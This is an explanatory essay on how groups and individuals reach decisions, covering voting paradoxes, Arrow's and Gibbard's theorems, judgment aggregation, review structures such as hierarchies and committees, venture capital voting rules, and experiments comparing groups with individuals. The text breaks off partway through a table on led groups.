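Ann and Cara prefer R to P, Ann and Ben prefer P to B, and Ben and Cara prefer B to R. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative to it.

If each of the three people is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this share rises with the number of people and options, but it can be much lower if preferences differ even slightly but systematically from this random model. Preferences in real groups usually follow some pattern, so cycles are probably rarer than the model suggests.

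### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without problems like this. He proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the list in its now standard form:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings that the members might have.
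- Ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails only the ordering condition. The Borda count always gives a ranking but fails independence, because moving a third option up or down a ballot changes the points of the other two.

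One way to prove the theorem is to show that the first four conditions concentrate power in one person. A set of members is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all of them do, whatever the other members think. The Pareto condition makes the whole group decisive.

First, a set of members that can prevail over everyone else on one pair of options can prevail on every pair. Suppose a set can get R ranked above P when all the outsiders disagree. Suppose also that its members rank R first, P second and B third, while the outsiders put P above both R and B. The group ranks R above P because the set prevails there, and P above B because everyone does. To avoid a cycle, it must rank R above B. But the outsiders could have ranked R and B either way, and by independence the group's ranking of those two depends only on how individuals rank them. So the group ranks R above B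 whenever everyone in the set does, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

Next, a decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has Ann's ranking, the second has Ben's and everyone outside the set has Cara's. Both parts rank P above B, so the group does too. If the group ranks P above R, the second part has prevailed alone, since everyone else ranks R above P. Otherwise, the group ranks R at least level with P, and since it ranks P above B, it must rank R above B. Only the first part ranks R above B, so the first part has prevailed alone. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator.

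### What a dictator is in the theorem

A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences the group always shares. Other people's preferences can still matter when the dictator is indifferent between two options. A dictator may have no power, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Zelig is a conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, he and his neighbour always form a majority, so the result always matches Zelig's preferences. Arrow's universal domain condition excludes this case because it requires the rule to handle rankings in which Zelig disagrees with both colleagues.

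The theorem doesn't show that a leader chooses better than a group, because none of its conditions concerns whether the choices are good. A dictatorship meets the first four conditions simply because it copies one person's ranking, and it would still meet them if that person were the most foolish member or were picked at random. It fails the fifth, and every rule must fail at least one. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments. Someone who thinks an occasional cycle is less bad than ignoring eight people out of nine can accept the theorem and still prefer majority voting.

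The theorem also applies to a leader who wants to serve all nine colleagues and knows only how each of them ranks the options. She needs a rule for combining those rankings, and any rule she chooses has the same defects it would have if the group used it without her.

### Voting strategically

Arrow's theorem is about ranking all the options, but a group often only needs to pick one, as Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently proved a similar result for this case. Suppose a rule accepts any rankings, always names exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win. Then either it is a dictatorship, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

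The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the Borda count. Three voters rank four options, giving four points to their first choice, down to one for their last. The first voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of the ballot, B drops to 9 points and A wins.

The trick works only because C and D are on the ballot. Nobody wants either of them, but the first voter can lower B's score by ranking them above B. With only A and B on the ballot, B would win by two votes to one and no false ballot could help A. The trick can also backfire. If the other two voters respond by moving A to the bottom, B and C tie for first with 9 points each, although all three voters think C is worse than both A and B.

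Strategic voting can be less devious than that. In the nine-member vote, plurality picks R, which the two supporters of P like least. If those two vote for B, a compromise they prefer to R, B wins five to four. Some supporters of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader did the same when they voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that this kind of manipulation is harmless. Manipulation also requires knowing roughly how others will vote, and under some rules, working out which false ballot would help is computationally hard. These obstacles protect a large electorate better than a nine-member committee that has been arguing about the product for a month.

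Gibbard's proof covers every procedure that doesn't involve chance, including those that don't use ballots. If the group instead draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, nobody can gain by lying, but this amounts to picking a leader by lot for each decision.

### Options that lie on a line

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle any combination of rankings, but real preferences are often more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences over budgets and tax rates are often single-peaked.

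The options in the nine-member vote also fit on a line, ordered by how much programming the company would take on. Rewriting requires the most, patching some and buying the least. Counting members along the line from either end, the fifth is the middle person and favours P. Black proved that the middle person's favourite on such a line beats every other option by a majority, as P does here. The options in the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cara don't fit on such a line, because each is somebody's last choice, and the middle of three options on a line can't be anyone's last choice.

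Choosing the middle person's favourite also removes the reason to lie. Suppose five people want budgets of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, so the median is $30,000. The person who wants $40,000 gains nothing by asking for a million, because the median stays at $30,000. They can move it only by asking for less than $30,000, which takes the result further from what they want. If the group used the average instead, that person could raise the budget from $30,000 to $40,000 by asking for $90,000.

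It isn't clear how often a group's options can be ordered along a single line that fits every member's preferences. There may be no such line if members care about both cost and risk. Discussion might help by getting people to agree on what the choice is about, even if they still disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence consistent with this from deliberative polls, in which researchers recorded participants' preferences before and after group discussion.

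### Asking how strongly people feel

A ranking doesn't show whether someone slightly prefers an option or would resign if it lost. Suppose the nine members also rate each option from 0 to 10. The four who favour R care a lot and give R 10, P 3 and B 0. The three who favour B give B 7, P 6 and R 5. The two who favour P give P 7, B 5 and R 4. These ratings fit the original rankings, but R now has the highest total, with 63 points to P's 44 and B's 31.

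Arrow excluded such information on purpose, because he thought that comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning". Amartya Sen, also an economist, later showed that numbers for strength of preference avoid the impossibility only if one person's numbers can be compared with another's. If they can, several rules meet Arrow's other conditions. One adds up everyone's welfare, and another favours the option under which the worst-off person does best.

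Choosing by total gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the five people who dislike R all give it 0 and give P 10, P wins by 62 points to 40. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed using each option's median grade instead, so that someone whose grade is already above the median can't raise the median by giving a higher one. With the original ratings, the medians are 6 for P and 5 for each of the others, so P wins. Median grades satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, but voters can still gain by voting strategically when the aim is to pick a winner. The grades are also of little use if one person calls "good" what another calls "acceptable". The group still has to choose a rule, since the total and the median give different winners from the same ratings.

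Arrow eventually became more sympathetic to grading. In a 2012 interview, he noted that his theorem didn't cover ballots on which voters call options good or bad, and that such ballots change "the nature of voting".

### Shortlists and the order of votes

These impossibilities disappear when there are only two options. Majority rule then gives a clear result unless there is a tie, and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and ensures that a tied or winning option wins if a voter shifts towards it.

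But someone has to reduce the options to two, and that person may settle the outcome. In the nine-member vote, P wins any contest it is in, so B wins if P is left off the shortlist. When the preferences form a cycle, the order of voting alone can decide the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a chair who wants R can start with P against B.

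A chair can even get the group to choose an option that every member likes less than another one available. Suppose there is a fourth option, Q, which is the same rewrite as R from a more expensive contractor, and everyone ranks it just below R. The chair first puts R against B, and B wins with the votes of Ben and Cara. The chair then puts B against P, and P wins with the votes of Ann and Ben. In the last vote, Q beats P because Ann and Cara prefer even an expensive rewrite to a patch. Everyone has voted honestly and the majority has won each vote, but the group has chosen Q when all three members prefer R.

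### When a majority's reasons contradict its decision

Majorities can contradict themselves even when members want the same thing. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is ready and its market is large. Each of them reasons correctly from their own beliefs:

| | Is it ready? | Is the market large? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
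| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on all three questions, it will agree that the product is ready and that the market is large, but decide not to launch. Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general form the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme case in which workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet every worker opposes the plan.

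The questions needn't come up at the same meeting. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to vote on whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no rule can accept any set of rational individual judgments, treat all members equally, treat all propositions in the same way, and always give judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. Among the three directors, "it is ready", "the market is large" and "it is not the case that both are true" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats people and propositions equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. If the board rejects them all, rejecting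 the third means it must hold that the first two are both true. That implies that the product is ready, which the board has also rejected.

The usual replies no longer treat all propositions the same way. Under a premise-based rule, the board votes on readiness and market size and derives the launch decision from those votes, so the product launches. Under a conclusion-based rule, the board votes only on the launch, so the product doesn't launch and the board has no agreed reason for the decision.

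If the premises are matters of fact, one can compare the two rules' accuracy. Suppose each director is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently of all the other judgments. When the product is ready and the market is large, voting on the premises leads to a launch 61 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 49 per cent. But when just one condition holds, voting on the premises wrongly leads to a launch 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the conclusion. To recommend a good launch, a director has to be right about both premises, which happens only 49 per cent of the time. Because that is less than half, Condorcet's theorem implies that a very large board voting on the conclusion will reject almost every good product, while one voting on the premises will almost always be right.

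The premise-based rule has weaknesses too. Director 2, who thinks the market is too small, can block the launch by falsely voting that the product isn't ready. Members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises, and under rules that settle questions one at a time, the order of the questions can determine the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes voting cycles as a case of the same problem, with "R is better than P" as one of the propositions. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows from a more general theorem about combining judgments.

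### What a single leader gains and loses

Another of List and Pettit's solutions is to give up treating members equally and let one person's judgments stand for the group's. If that person is consistent, so is the group. Ann, Ben or Cara, deciding alone, would never choose Q while R was available, and any of the three directors would give reasons that match the decision. Consistency matters to an organisation that has to explain its decisions or build on earlier ones.

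Experiments have found that some individuals' preferences form cycles too. May suggested in 1954 that this happens because they prefer whichever option is better on most criteria. A leader who compares products this way on price, quality and speed can have cyclic preferences, just as a group of three voters can.

A single leader's consistency can leave the other members worse off. If the company picks one of the nine at random to decide, there is a seven-in-nine chance that the choice will be R, which five people rank last, or B, which four rank last. A leader who favours B would choose it over P to gain one point on her own ratings, even though her four colleagues who favour R would each lose three. She could ask how strongly her colleagues feel and take that into account, but her position doesn't require her to, and colleagues who expect her to do so have a reason to exaggerate.

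A group can get some of the consistency without giving one person every decision. List and Pettit suggest letting one person decide only when the group's votes contradict one another, with a right of appeal if enough members object. That person would have no say over the launch if the directors' majority votes were consistent.

When a group votes, whoever writes the shortlist, orders the votes or picks the rule can influence the result. If majority preferences form a cycle, even a chair with no vote can decide it. A leader who sees every option doesn't have this problem, because the order in which she considers them needn't affect her choice. But if her deputies prepare the shortlist, they can steer her too.

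## Which decision structure approves good projects and stops bad ones?

Banks, publishers and research funders regularly decide whether to approve loans, manuscripts or grants. Even if everyone involved wants the same thing, they can reject a good project or approve a bad one. Condorcet's theorem doesn't distinguish between these errors, but one may do far more harm than the other. An organisation can make one error less common, but the other more common, by changing whose approval a project needs.

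Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two structures. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a junior evaluator and then from a senior one. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects goes to another, and either can approve it. They had whole economies in mind. An inventor whom one firm turns down can try another, but if a single agency makes all such decisions, an idea it rejects goes unused. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the committee, whose members all review every project and approve it if at least a set number vote yes.

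The model assumes that evaluators share a goal, are equally able, err independently and communicate only a yes or a no. If each evaluator approves a type of project with probability p, a hierarchy of n evaluators approves it with probability pⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a committee that needs k approvals out of n, Condorcet's formula gives the probability when the sum starts at k instead of at a bare majority. The organisation does the calculation twice, once with the evaluators' approval rate for good projects and once with their rate for bad ones.

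Suppose each evaluator approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and half of all projects are good. The last two columns of the table give the average value per project when a bad project loses 1 and a good one gains either 1 or 10.

| Structure | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Value if good gains 1 | Value if good gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single leader | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | 3.85 |
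| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 3.16 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | 4.55 |
| Committee, two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.34 | 4.37 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4.50 |

When gains and losses are equal, the committee does best. It approves more good projects and fewer bad ones than the single leader, whereas the hierarchy and the polyarchy each make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. A single leader would have to approve about 90 per cent of good projects and 22 per cent of bad ones to match the committee.

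When the two evaluators disagree, the hierarchy rejects the project and the polyarchy approves it. Otherwise the two structures reach the same result. The evaluators disagree on 32 per cent of good projects and 42 per cent of bad ones, so disagreement is evidence that a project is bad, and the hierarchy is right to reject it. Stricter evaluators, who approve 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, disagree on 48 per cent of good projects and only 18 per cent of bad ones, so their disagreement is evidence that a project is good. Sah and Stiglitz show that when good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy earns more if the two approval rates add up to less than one.

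### When one approval should be enough

If a good project gains 10, the polyarchy moves from last place among the four structures to first. But it only just beats approving every project without review, which in turn beats the single leader and the committee. The leader saves an average of 0.7 per bad project by rejecting 70 per cent of them, but loses an average of 2 per good project by rejecting 20 per cent of them.

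The committee does worse than the polyarchy because its threshold is too high. The same three people would earn 4.63 per project if they approved any project that at least one of them liked. Exactly one of the three votes yes on 9.6 per cent of good projects and 44.1 per cent of bad ones, so a project with only one supporter is about 4.6 times as likely to be bad as good. Approving it is worthwhile only if a good project gains more than 4.6 times what a bad one loses.

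A committee should require more approvals when good projects are rare. If only one project in ten is good, and gains and losses are equal, a committee that requires two approvals out of three loses about 0.10 per project, while one that requires all three gains about 0.03. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a worse pool of projects calls for more approvals. The number of approvals required should also rise as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. If evaluators are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, the committee should require roughly one more approval for every two members it adds. In that case, the best threshold also gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members improve.

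As with voting and averaging, extra evaluators add nothing if they always make the same mistakes.

### The cost of another opinion

Reviews take time and money, and some structures need more of them than others. Each project always gets one review from the single leader or three from the committee. In the hierarchy, the second evaluator sees only the 55 per cent of projects that the first approves, so a project gets 1.55 reviews on average. In the polyarchy, the second evaluator sees only the 45 per cent that the first rejects, so the average is 1.45.

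If a good project gains 1, a bad one loses 1 and each review costs e, the average value per project is 0.25 − e for the single leader, 0.275 − 1.55e for the hierarchy, 0.225 − 1.45e for the polyarchy and 0.34 − 3e for the committee. The committee does best when e is below about 0.045, and the single leader does best from there to 0.25, apart from a tiny range around 0.045 in which the hierarchy leads. Once a review costs 0.25, reviewing projects is no longer worthwhile. If each project stands to gain or lose $1 million, the single leader does best when a review costs between about $45,000 and $250,000.

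A committee can save money by asking its third member only when the first two disagree, though this takes longer. It makes the same decisions with an average of 2.37 reviews, and does better than the single leader until a review costs about 0.066. Sah and Stiglitz point out that members who review a project at the same time avoid the delay of passing it along, which matters when a competitor might get there first. Delay is worst in a hierarchy, where every approved project has to go through all the levels.

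### Structures between the extremes

An organisation can also combine these structures. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) extend the analysis to the full range of structures between hierarchy and polyarchy. They prove which arrangement of a given number of fallible people is most reliable, and apply their method to a bank.

The way evaluators are arranged can greatly affect how much they earn. With equal gains and losses, the four evaluators from the earlier example earn 0.20 per project if all four must approve and 0.12 if any one can approve a project alone. If they work in two pairs, where both members of a pair must approve a project and the second pair sees whatever the first rejects, they earn 0.35. A committee that needs three approvals out of four earns slightly more, 0.37, but requires four reviews per project, while the pairs average about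 2.5. The pairs are therefore the better choice once a review costs more than about 0.012.

A more complicated structure can do worse than a simple one. Suppose nine people form three committees of three, each committee decides by majority, and a project needs the support of two committees. They approve 97.0 per cent of good projects and 12.0 per cent of bad ones. A simple majority vote among the same nine people does better on both counts, approving 98.0 per cent of good projects and 9.9 per cent of bad ones. Engineers have proved that nesting committees within committees without limit can eliminate errors, but Sah and Stiglitz explain that this works because the number of reviewers is unlimited. A single committee with a suitable threshold would also eliminate errors if it grew without limit.

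### Champions in venture capital

Venture capital firms invest in young companies, most of which return little or nothing while a few earn very large returns. By the reasoning above, such firms should let a single enthusiastic partner approve a deal. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) asked 55 of the largest American firms how their partners vote, and 35 replied. Their investment committees averaged about ten members.

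For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60 per cent of the firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought. Another 30 per cent allowed this unless someone vetoed it. At the next stage, only 20 per cent let one partner decide, and the share was lower still for more mature companies. Most of the firms invested at every stage, so the same partners were changing their rule to suit the type of investment. *Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports that the firms said they let one partner decide in order to catch exceptional companies.

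The returns fit this explanation. In data on 8,603 financing rounds, at least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but one at the 99th percentile returned 125 times the money invested. Among the latest-stage rounds, the median returned 0.3 times the investment and the 99th percentile only 20 times.

In Malenko and colleagues' model, a start-up's value is the sum of many separate traits, such as its team, technology and market, and each partner can judge one of them. Their argument depends on both the size of the potential gain and whether outstanding companies tend to be very good at everything or extraordinary at one thing.

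This depends on how the traits vary. Suppose a trait's value exceeds x with probability x^−1.7, which makes extreme values rare but not negligible. The chance that at least one of five traits exceeds 100 is about one in 500. The chance that all five exceed 20, which would also bring the total to at least 100, is less than one in 100 billion. So a start-up worth that much probably has one extraordinary trait, and four of the five partners may see nothing special. If the traits instead follow a bell curve, five traits that are each two standard deviations above average are over a hundred trillion times more likely than one trait that is ten above. Most partners would see the strengths of such a company, so a majority vote would approve it.

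Malenko and colleagues also gave a numerical example with five partners, twenty relevant traits and a fund that makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7 per cent if one champion is enough, 20.2 per cent under majority rule and 15 per cent under unanimity. The example assumes that the partners judge independently, which Malenko and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the champion rule's advantage. The survey doesn't show whether firms that use the rule earn more than firms that don't.

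The champion rule gives individuals a great deal of power, but it differs from having a single leader because several people can each approve a project and none of them can block one. In the model, five partners who can each judge a different one of twenty traits will approve about a quarter of the most extreme successes, because one of them can judge the extraordinary trait in a quarter of cases. By the same reasoning, a leader who relied on one partner's expertise would find one in twenty.

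When one champion is enough to approve a deal, each partner can also push through a pet project. If partners care too much about the traits they personally evaluate, or about their own careers, the losses from bad deals outweigh the gains from exceptional ones, and majority voting works better. Malenko and colleagues suggest that this may be why large companies don't seem to use champions when they choose research projects.

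### Members adjust to the rule

Lowering the number of votes needed to approve a project can change how people vote. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, where promising companies often failed to get enough votes. The firm decided that a single yes vote would be enough, hoping to make many more investments. Its partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the desired effect.

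Piezunka and Schilke had participants play partners in a venture capital firm and vote on start-ups. Participants were less likely to vote yes when fewer yes votes were needed to invest, which offset some of the effect of the lower threshold. They had good reason to be careful, much like jurors who vote to acquit someone they think guilty. When one yes is enough, it changes the outcome only if everyone else has voted no, which is a worrying sign about the company.

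This caution can be useful. Suppose three partners normally each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. If one yes is enough, they fund 99.2 per cent of good projects and 65.7 per cent of bad ones. If each partner responds to the rule by approving only 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, they fund 93.6 and 27.1 per cent. When a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, this caution nearly doubles the value per project, from 0.17 to 0.33. When a good project gains 10 and a bad one still loses 1, caution lowers the value slightly, from 4.63 to 4.54, because the partners miss more good projects.

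An organisation that changes its threshold therefore can't predict the result from its old voting records. The threshold still makes some difference in practice. Piezunka and Schilke cite a large study of mutual funds, which found that funds that combined votes differently made different investments.

### Sending the decision to an expert

So far every evaluator has been equally able, but organisations often employ people who know about different things. Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, compared four ways of using them: letting one individual decide, delegating each decision to the relevant expert, taking a majority vote and averaging everyone's opinion. Delegation does best when members have different expertise, the organisation can tell who the right expert is, and its people's knowledge fits the demands of the environment. Otherwise voting or averaging may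 be best, depending on how broad the organisation's knowledge is.

The second condition is demanding. Suppose three people estimate a project's value, with independent errors that average zero and have standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. The expected squared error is 1 for the expert, who has the smallest standard deviation, and 35/9, or about 3.9, for the average of the three estimates. If the organisation picks one of the other two people by mistake, the expected squared error is 9 or 25, an average of 17. Delegation therefore beats averaging only if the organisation picks the expert more than about 82 per cent of the time.

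Radical change can undermine the third condition. If a new technology leaves all three people with a standard deviation of 5, nobody is more accurate than the others, so delegating gives an expected squared error of 25, while averaging reduces it to 8.3. A firm that rightly relied on specialists in a stable market may need to pool opinions when the market changes, at least until someone learns the new one.

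Expertise also costs money. Querbes, Bleda and Healey (2021), in *Costs of collective wisdom*, simulated 1,500 organisations that could spend limited resources on improving members' knowledge of an opportunity or on involving more members in the decision. Most of the simulations used five people, who judged an opportunity more accurately the closer it was to what they knew.

Averaging did best when the organisation spent very little on knowledge, because nobody was reliable enough to decide alone. With moderate spending on both knowledge and inclusion, delegation did best. Averaging did worse there because it gave weight to the few members who were still badly informed. Majority voting sometimes tied for best but never beat both other methods. All three methods beat a randomly chosen individual.

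Delegation had an advantage in the main simulations, where most of the training went to people who already knew the most about the opportunity. It lost that advantage when the training went to random members or to the least knowledgeable. Delegation did better in groups of three, while pooling did better in groups of ten. Delegation therefore looks less generally useful in Querbes and colleagues' work than in Csaszar and Eggers's, because an organisation has to pay for the conditions that favour it.

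### Handing over votes

Members can also decide for themselves when to defer. Under liquid democracy, each person either votes or gives their vote to someone better informed. Like weighted voting, this gives better judges more influence, but the members set the weights. The appeal is obvious when everyone knows who the experts are, but members can easily delegate too much.

A group of five must choose between two options. One member is a known expert who is right 70 per cent of the time. Each of the others knows their own accuracy, which is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 70 per cent. If all five vote, the majority is right 71.7 per cent of the time. If the other four give their votes to the expert, the group is right only 70 per cent of the time, because it uses none of what those four know.

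The group does better if people delegate only when their own judgement is little better than guessing. If the roughly one in five non-experts with an accuracy below about 54 per cent delegate, the group is right 73.1 per cent of the time. If everyone below 60 per cent delegates, accuracy falls to 71.8 per cent, and with more delegation the group soon does worse than a plain majority vote. The possible gain is also small in a group of fifteen with three such experts, where careful delegation raises accuracy from 83.2 to 84.3 per cent.

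Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time can still add information by voting independently, even when the expert is plainly the better judge. The expert is already voting, so delegating to them replaces an independent opinion with a copy of one already counted. Abstaining is a milder way to defer, because it increases the influence of all the remaining voters, not just the expert.

### Will the experts find out, and will they admit it if they don't?

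A leader who consults experts depends on them to do the work and report honestly. In *Delegation to a Group*, Fehrler and Janas (2021) studied experts who care mainly about looking competent. A manager can ask each of them separately and then decide, or let them confer in private and decide as a group.

In their model, an expert can pay to investigate which of two options is right. A competent expert who pays always finds out, while an incompetent one usually learns nothing. If the manager asks in private, an expert who knows nothing has a reason to bluff, because admitting ignorance would reveal incompetence. The experts have no such reason to bluff each other, because the manager sees only the group's decision. They all look better if that decision is right, so those who know nothing can safely defer to those who know.

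Decisions can be much less accurate when experts present guesses as knowledge. In Fehrler and Janas's experiment, half of the experts were competent and the rest had a 10 per cent chance of learning the answer if they paid. If information is free and everyone investigates, an expert knows the answer 55 per cent of the time. Two experts who share what they know fail only when neither knows and they guess wrong, so they should be right about 90 per cent of the time. A manager who consults them separately can't tell which recommendations are guesses. Each recommendation is right 77.5 per cent of the time, and a second one doesn't improve the manager's accuracy, because the manager can only guess when the two conflict.

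Delegation has the opposite effect on effort. An expert who advises the manager alone gets full credit for being right. In a group, a colleague may already have the answer, so gathering information may achieve nothing. In the model, experts consulted one by one gather at least as much information as a group, and more when information is fairly hard to get. In that case, the manager should consult them separately.

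Fehrler and Janas tested these predictions with 324 participants, in groups of one manager and two experts. Other participants rated how likely each expert was to be competent, and experts earned up to 100 points from these ratings. Information cost 0, 10 or 30 points. Experts who didn't know the answer admitted it in 78 per cent of their messages to each other, but in only 36 per cent of their messages to a manager. At the highest price, the model predicted that all competent experts would buy information when consulted separately and that none would when deciding as a group, but 70 per cent and 60 per cent did.

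Because effort dropped so little, groups that shared information honestly made more accurate decisions even at the highest price, as they did when information was free. At the middle price, the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants may have bought more information than a real committee would, since few mentioned, when asked afterwards, whether they had been deciding alone or in a group. Experts who face weeks of work instead of a 30-point charge might notice sooner that a colleague could do the work for them.

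Most managers still preferred to keep control. After twenty rounds with both methods, only 25 to 37 per cent chose to delegate, depending on the price. In another version of the experiment, the experts conferred and made a recommendation, but the manager had the final say. Managers followed the recommendation 98.5 per cent of the time, yet 54 per cent chose to consult the experts separately when given the choice. Some said they were curious about the individual messages. A leader in this position can keep the final decision and still get the benefit of private discussion if she asks for one joint recommendation and doesn't find out who knew what.

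### What members learn from group decisions

A structure that makes good decisions today may leave its members less able to make them later. Piezunka, Aggarwal and Posen argue in *The Aggregation–Learning Trade-off* that structures that are good at combining what individuals know can be bad at helping them learn.

A good group hides its members' mistakes. Suppose eleven people decide by majority, and each is independently right 80 per cent of the time. When one of them is wrong, the group still makes the right decision about 97 per cent of the time. A member who looks only at the group's results will see almost nothing but success, and has little reason to rethink a faulty method. In a group of three such people, the other two correct 64 per cent of a member's mistakes. A leader who decides alone has no colleagues to outvote her when she is wrong, so she has more opportunity to learn from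 her mistakes, although the organisation suffers the consequences.

Members can recover some of this feedback by writing down their own judgments before the vote and checking them against the results. The same records would help the organisation find its experts, which delegation and weighted voting both require. But the records work only for projects that went ahead, since a rejected project usually has no result to check. Evaluators in a hierarchy that rejects good projects may therefore never discover that they are too strict, whereas a polyarchy's evaluators will see many of their bad approvals fail.

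## What happens when groups and individuals are given the same task?

Many central banks now set interest rates by committee instead of leaving the decision to one governor. The economist Alan Blinder sat on such a committee as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve's board, and came to think that committees are slow to change course. To test this, Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, gave Princeton students two tasks to do both alone and in groups of five.

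In the first task, a computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of blue and red balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and players had to say which colour it was. They could draw up to 40 balls before answering. Players started with 40 points, gained 60 for a right answer, and lost one for each draw between the change and their answer. Groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for individuals, and averaged 86.8 points to the individuals' 83.7.

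The second task was to manage a simulated economy for twenty quarters by setting its interest rate. Each quarter was worth 100 points, minus one for every tenth of a percentage point by which unemployment missed 5 per cent or inflation missed 2 per cent. Each change in the interest rate cost ten points. Two equations ran the economy:

unemployment − 5 = 0.6 × (last quarter's unemployment − 5) + 0.3 × (last quarter's real interest rate − 5) − G + noise

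inflation = weighted average of the last four quarters' inflation − 0.5 × (last quarter's unemployment − 5) + noise

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, and G stands for changes in demand, such as government spending. G starts at zero and jumps permanently to 0.3 or −0.3 at a random point in the first ten quarters. If it rises, unemployment falls, and a quarter later inflation starts to climb. Leaving the interest rate unchanged then makes things worse, because higher inflation lowers the real interest rate and stimulates the economy further. The students knew that demand would change, but not in which direction or by how much, and they could easily mistake noise for the change.

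Groups averaged 88.3 points and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first interest rate change in the wrong direction 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for individuals.

Groups were no slower to act than individuals, which surprised Blinder and Morgan. Groups waited an average of 2.30 quarters after the change in demand before moving the interest rate, and individuals waited 2.45, a difference that could easily be chance. In the urn task, groups took 6.60 draws and individuals 6.40. These figures measure how much evidence people wanted before acting. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the discussions, but they were quite certain that groups took longer to decide. The extra time hardly matters for setting interest rates, but it would matter to a company that pays five people to attend the meeting.

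Each group played half its rounds by majority rule and half by unanimous agreement. Scores in the economic game were almost the same under both rules, 88.0 and 88.6. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always gave in at once, so majority decisions usually became unanimous. People with more at stake than a student's winnings might hold out longer.

The groups led in the economic game partly because the individuals were inexperienced. The students played ten rounds alone, ten together, ten more alone and a final ten together. Their solo scores rose by 3.2 per cent between the two solo stretches, to nearly 87, so experienced individuals were less than two points behind the groups. But solo scores didn't improve within either stretch, which suggests that the students learned from playing together, although a group can also stop its members learning if it hides their mistakes.

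### Groups with a designated leader

Every real monetary policy committee has a leader. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, tested whether having a leader helps by repeating the economic game with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in 21 groups of four and 21 groups of eight. Everyone played twelve rounds alone, twelve with their group and twelve more alone.

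In 22 of the groups, the student with the highest score in the first twelve rounds became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. The others could see that the leader had earned the position, although nobody told them the leader's score.

| Type of group | Average score alone, beforehand | Score as a group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
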